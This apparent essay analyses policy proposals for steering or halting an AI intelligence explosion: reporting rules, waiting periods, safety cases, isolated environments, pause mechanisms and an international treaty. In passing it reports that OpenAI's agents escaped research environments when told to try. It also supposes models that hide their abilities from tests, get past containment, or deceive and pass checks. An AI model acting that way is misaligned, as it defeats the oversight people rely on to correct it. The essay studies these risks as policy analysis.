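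Companies would also report standard figures to governments and outside auditors, such as how much of the research AI does, how fast algorithms improve and how AI takes part in important research decisions. They would break down their spending into people, chips for experiments and chips that run AI researchers. This would help outsiders tell whether AI labour or extra compute is causing an acceleration, which they could not do for Anthropic. Chan and colleagues find that current reporting rules, including those of California, New York and the EU, either don't adequately cover AI research inside companies or don't specify which indicators to report.

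Safety requirements would make further training or deployment depend on precautions, such as reliable monitoring of the automated research. GovAI's summary, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, uses the term "speed limit" for a cap on how much capabilities may grow in a given period. Such a cap would need a measure of capability that companies can't easily game, and it would have to cover unreleased models. Letting every company improve by the same amount each year would be unfair, because those that are behind could never catch up with the leader. A common ceiling that rises over time would avoid this, but somebody would have to decide how fast it rises.

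Some tests and some automated research would have to take place in isolated environments, such as air-gapped networks, which have no connection to other networks. Isolation makes it harder to steal a model and harder for a model to escape. But researchers constantly bring in outside software and take out results, and each transfer could allow a theft or an escape. A company's word that an environment is isolated isn't enough, since OpenAI's agents got out of its research environments when OpenAI told them to try.

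Data centres would need ways to pause a particular research job, agreed beforehand with the companies that run the centres. An operator who can see only that the chips are busy has to stop every job or none, and may hesitate to stop them all if a hospital's software runs in the same building. The stop also has to be quicker than OpenAI's in September, which came more than two hours after the alarm.

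Finally, Chan and colleagues want tools for checking compliance with possible future international agreements. If two governments decide during an intelligence explosion to slow down, they can only rely on tools that somebody has already built and tested.

All these powers could be misused. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed rule could let a government slow every company except its favourite. Applying the same published thresholds to every company and letting companies appeal to a court would reduce that danger, but an appeal that suspends the order would delay an urgent stop.

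### Amodei's three steps and his outline of a law

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed a narrower programme in September:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators continuing access to its work, much like an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

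He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak for people to learn much about dangerous AI by studying them. Today's models are strong enough for that, and he believes an extra year or two of alignment work before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

The first step has begun. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*, six METR researchers have had access at Anthropic similar to an employee's since mid-October. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz welcomes this but says the companies are withholding some of what they promised evaluators, partly to protect their intellectual property.

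The second step may need new law. Amodei says some useful kinds of coordination are legally difficult, and competition law is an obstacle when rivals agree to hold back their products. The third step has a different problem, because China has little reason to join an arrangement that keeps it behind unless its leaders fear an uncontrolled intelligence explosion more than coming second. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei doesn't want a slowdown to let China overtake the United States, and that he supports restrictions on selling it advanced chips.

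Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk backed Amodei but thought research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would neither prevent nor slow an intelligence explosion, which would mostly take place inside the companies.

In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes its five principles in detail:

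- Companies must assess the risks when they start to train a frontier model and when they start to use it internally, as well as before release. They must also publish serious incidents.
- A government body, or an outside party it authorises, tests models and audits companies. The authorities can block training, internal use or release if the risk to society is unacceptable.
- Independent evaluators have access similar to an employee's.
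- A much more capable model may not help improve the next one for about 60 to 90 days, and the regulator can extend the wait.
- Safety and security standards rise with a model's capability, and the authorities can block a model that falls short.

The waiting period is easier to enforce than most conditions, because an inspector mainly needs to check the dates and a record of what the model worked on. Its length matters a lot because the wait repeats with each generation. Over 20 generations, the 14-day wait that Anthropic is trying out adds up to 40 weeks, and a 90-day wait to almost five years.

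The 14-day rule has two loopholes. A company might improve its AI in steps too small to count as a new generation. Anthropic also lets a new model do safety and security research during the 14 days, once the company has confirmed the model is safe to use internally. This is sensible, since people want that research done quickly, but some safety research also makes AI more capable.

### Safety cases for training runs

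OpenAI's new internal reviews cover models that it has already trained. A safety case for a training run has to be made earlier, when there is no model to test. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) already included training among the decisions that developers should be able to justify with a safety case.

For a large training run, the argument might go like this:

1. Smaller models suggest that the new one will stay below a stated level of ability at hacking and AI research.
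2. If the prediction is wrong, tests during training will show it before the model becomes dangerous.
3. If the tests show it, staff can stop the run, and the model will not have been able to reach the internet in the meantime.

Reviewers could challenge each step separately. The first is the least reliable, because new abilities can surprise developers, so the other two have to work even when the first fails. The steps can also fail together, because a model that can hide its abilities from the tests may also be good at getting past the containment.

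Feakins, Habli and Morgan write in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that a safety case applies to deployment in a given context. That context is much less clear for a training run that may produce an AI researcher. A model that is safe to train in isolation might still be unsafe to put in charge of developing its successor, so permission to train it should not count as permission to give it that role.

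In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, written for the nonprofit Institute for Security and Technology, Jackson instead asks how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. In one configuration, for example, AI might suggest experiments that people choose and run. In another, it might also start the training runs and judge the results. An auditor could see that difference without measuring how intelligent the system is. But a company could stay on the permitted side of such a line by having an employee click "approve" on everything.

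### The argument for prohibition

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques and current understanding would lead to human extinction. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, work at MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky founded. They take that claim as their starting point and give reasons to think that alignment is hard:

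1. Developers don't write an AI's goals. Training sets hundreds of billions of numbers or more, and nobody can read them well enough to predict what the AI will do in a new situation.
2. AI systems are nevertheless getting better at pursuing goals through long tasks.
3. Developers still can't reliably stop their models from lying, exploiting loopholes or giving in to users who want harmful help. These problems should be far easier than aligning a superintelligence.
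4. The hardest problems will probably appear only when AI is so capable that people couldn't recover from a failure.

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that development has to stop before such AI exists. Their conclusion doesn't require certainty about any step of the argument, because they consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable. Someone who thinks they are probably wrong could therefore still support a halt. Jones's model leads to a similar conclusion under most of its assumptions, but in Bostrom's, launching can be the better choice even when the risk is above 10%.

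The evidence on the third step has changed the most since 2025. Automated researchers have reduced several well-known failures in small models, but much stronger models have broken into real organisations. Scher and colleagues accept that automated alignment research might work if companies were far more careful. They still call it an irresponsible gamble, because early systems may be too weak to solve alignment quickly, and systems that are strong enough may be too dangerous to rely on.

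### The draft agreement

Under the agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition that nearly every other country would eventually join. It would limit the total number of calculations used to train a model:

- Above 10^24, training is illegal.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, it needs approval and monitoring.
- Below 10^22, anyone may train a model freely.

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, so nobody could legally train even that model again. People could keep using existing models, and the agreement exempts safe AI for particular purposes, such as self-driving cars.

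To enforce the limits, the coalition would locate the world's AI chips, track new ones from the factory, and monitor how their owners use them. Outside monitored buildings, it would prohibit any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about half a million dollars in 2025. If each chip performs roughly 10^15 useful calculations a second, 16 of them would need a week to reach the lower threshold and about two years to reach the upper one.

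These limits would not hold for long if algorithms kept improving. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a training run that needs no permission could produce a model as good as one that takes 10^24 calculations today. They would therefore also prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence, and check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. They believe this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. They concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

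Countries that broke the rules would face diplomatic pressure and sanctions, and if those failed, coalition members could take other steps to disrupt the project.

The halt could last for decades. The conditions for lifting it might include a record of alignment researchers solving the problems they take on over several years, an established consensus that their methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a single AI project under worldwide monitoring. Governments could add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power.

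That record would be hard to build during the halt. Researchers could study existing models, but they still wouldn't know whether their methods work on stronger ones, which is what worries Irving. Eventually someone would have to build a slightly stronger system, test it and decide whether to go further. The monitored project could do that, but it would then be steering development.

The draft is also quickly becoming outdated. It aimed to stop AI development before anyone built AI that could automate AI research. Scher and colleagues warned that limits on training would not be enough after that, because existing systems could find better algorithms. They also warned that controlling how people use those systems would be more invasive. Claude already leads about a quarter of Anthropic's research, so a government that adopted the agreement now might need those controls from the start.

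### Weak and strong recursion

Dean Ball argues in his newsletter Hyperdimensional that fear of recursive self-improvement could lead to rules against useful progress. He works at OpenAI, which could lose a lot from such rules, but says the views are his own.

Ball calls recursion weak when a technology helps people make more and better versions of it, as when railways carried the materials for more railways. Recursion is strong when the technology plans and carries out the development of its successor by itself. (Yampolskiy draws a different distinction, based on whether gains compound.) Ball thinks weak recursion is normal in the history of technology and that strong recursion has never happened. He reads METR's findings at Anthropic as evidence of weak recursion, because people probably still specify most of the tasks.

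"The Safe Singularity" calls for laws worldwide to keep humans in practical control of AI companies, and supports embedded evaluators, audits and compulsory incident reports. It opposes a ban on using AI to improve AI because a ban could hold back medicine and would damage safety work, since companies use AI to monitor their agents and find flaws in their security.

Ball is right that a complete ban on using AI in AI research would be a crude rule, but few serious proposals go that far. Amodei's waiting period would only delay one use of a new model. Scher and colleagues would forbid much more, including new general models that might be very good at biology, so Ball's worry about medicine applies mainly to the agreement they propose.

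Ball's distinction between weak and strong recursion is less useful for deciding when to intervene. Weak recursion can turn into strong recursion one task at a time, and it can be dangerous before then, because faster development may leave people too little time to check each generation of systems even while they still set the goals. Ball himself expects weak recursion to make the leading systems considerably riskier, perhaps within about a year.

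Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected Amodei's proposed slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins". That is a good reason not to let a rival build a controllable superintelligence first, but not to build one that nobody can control, because then neither country wins. Alberto also reports that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back China and preserve American dominance.

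### Why steering needs a way to stop

A binding rule for steering development must include a halt that takes effect when a condition isn't met. For example, a law might say that a successor may not start work until it has passed its safety tests. The law would be only advice if the company could carry on after a successor failed, so a failure has to halt the company, at least for that successor.

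A prohibition that can be lifted needs a rule for when to lift it. Somebody has to decide what evidence is good enough, collect it, and judge whether a stronger system meets the standard. Steering development requires the same steps.

| Proposal | What may continue at first | What would stop it | Who could stop it | What would let it resume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | Development, under requirements | An unmet requirement | Governments, with help from data centres | Meeting the requirement |
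| Amodei's outline | Development, with waiting periods | Unacceptable risk or weak safeguards | A public authority | Adequate safeguards, or the end of the wait |
| Ball | People using AI for AI research | Loss of practical human control | Left open, though he supports laws | Left open |
| Scher and colleagues | Existing models, narrow AI, small training runs | The agreement itself | The coalition | Proven alignment methods and strong controls |

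*Coordinated Pausing* shows how one scheme can both steer and prohibit development. Developers pause when a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities, and resume only when they reach set safety thresholds. In the scheme's four versions, the pressure to pause comes from public opinion, an agreement among developers, an auditor they share, or the law, which is the only one that binds companies that never agreed to take part.

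Steering and prohibition differ most when the evidence is unclear. Suppose 10 of 100 proposed training runs are dangerous, and tests correctly classify half of the dangerous runs and half of the safe ones but are inconclusive for the rest. If unclear cases may go ahead, five dangerous runs take place. If unclear cases must wait, none do, but 45 safe runs are delayed. If the tests correctly classified nine in ten runs of each kind, one dangerous run would go ahead under the first rule, and nine safe runs would have to wait under the second.

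The numbers are invented, and real tests also give wrong answers, but the example shows why people on both sides should want better tests. It also shows that steering can be strict. If developers must earn a licence before each large training run, unclear cases have to wait, as they would under a prohibition. Someone who expects a failure to be irreversible should prefer this licensing rule for the most important steps, such as letting a new model design its successor, and could accept a looser rule for the rest.

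Steering is a coherent strategy if it includes a real power to halt development. Mowshowitz would like Amodei to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if every country took part. The answer matters because Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" while asking for an authority that can block training. These positions are consistent if he means that a general pause is undesirable now. But his own principles would lead to a general pause if every leading model failed its tests at once.

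The power also has to work quickly. In a fast explosion, a three-month hearing could end several AI generations too late. The authority would need to be able to stop a run first and then hear the company's objections by a short deadline, so that a weak case can't keep the run on hold forever.

### Conditions that nobody can measure

If nobody can measure whether a condition has been met, a steering rule that relies on it would let everyone proceed, while a prohibition that lasts until it is met would never end. Chan and colleagues admit in a note that even defining an intelligence explosion precisely is a matter for future work.

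A law can avoid defining one by using measures that inspectors can observe, such as the number of days between generations, whether staff can shut a system down in a drill, and how many planted flaws reviewers catch. These can show that people still have the time and means to correct a mistake, which is a more modest claim than alignment and easier to check. They can't prove that a system is aligned, and a deceptive one could pass. Whether the system's goals are good would remain a matter of judgement, and the law should specify who makes it.

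### Companies that grade themselves

Mowshowitz suspects that a determined company could game any requirement for risk reports. He says Anthropic already keeps one safety framework for California law and a separate policy that it treats as its real one. Outside evaluators only partly solve this problem, since METR had no power to stop anything at Anthropic, which also redacted its report.

The obvious remedy is for a regulator to choose the auditors and for the auditors to report directly to the regulator, including on information the company keeps from the public. The regulator would need staff who understand frontier AI. Many of those people work for the companies, or may want to later, so the regulator would need to pay high salaries and have rules on conflicts of interest.

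### Rivals that don't comply

Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody else did, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei allows for, and large enough for the United States to take reasonable precautions. Whatever the size of the lead, a short wait uses up less of it than a long halt. One country can therefore begin to steer development alone, but a halt of several years requires nearly everybody to take part.

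A prohibition is in some ways easier to verify. Under the draft agreement, inspectors first have to determine whether chips are training a new model or running an existing one. Under a speed limit, they also have to determine what the running models are working on. An AI designing a better training method may look much the same from outside as one writing ordinary business software. International steering could therefore require more intrusive inspection of data centres than a ban on large training runs, although the draft agreement's ban on research is intrusive in other ways.

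### Halts that fail

A halt might break down, and a secret project might then be less careful than the open ones it replaced. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10% without a halt, and a halt has an even chance of holding. If it holds, the risk is removed. If it fails, a secret project goes ahead with a 20% risk of catastrophe. The overall risk is then still 10%. If the secret project were only as dangerous as open development, the halt would cut the overall risk to 5%. The quality of verification matters because it affects both how likely a secret project is and how far it gets.

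Scher and colleagues acknowledge that world leaders might one day have to weigh that danger against that of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. They also accept that tracking chips and researchers could help an authoritarian government. They reply that without an agreement, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology ever built.

Enforcing a halt could also start a conflict, though so could an intelligence explosion without one. Chan and colleagues warn that a country which expects a rival to gain a decisive lead may threaten or attack that rival first. They recommend that governments run war games and make clear in advance whether and how they would deter another country from scaling up automated research. A halt on both sides reduces the incentive to strike first, but only if each side can verify that the other has stopped.

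### Where official action stands

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Amodei says it advocates steps similar to his embedded evaluators. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so it lacks the power to stop development, which steering requires.

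A few days earlier, after Trump's meeting with Xi Jinping, the United States had announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to China and a regular dialogue on superintelligence, according to Axios. The channel could keep one side from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, but neither side would learn from it how many chips the other has or what those chips are used for.

Meanwhile, the companies have kept releasing their best models. *Страх от загуба на контрол* reports that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, the month Amodei announced the delay to its next model. Both Anthropic and OpenAI say they intend to slow this work, not stop it.

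A federal law like the one Amodei suggests may have a better chance from January 2027, when the Democrats take control of Congress. But Trump could veto it, as Punto Informatico points out, and Congress would then need a two-thirds majority in both houses to override the veto.
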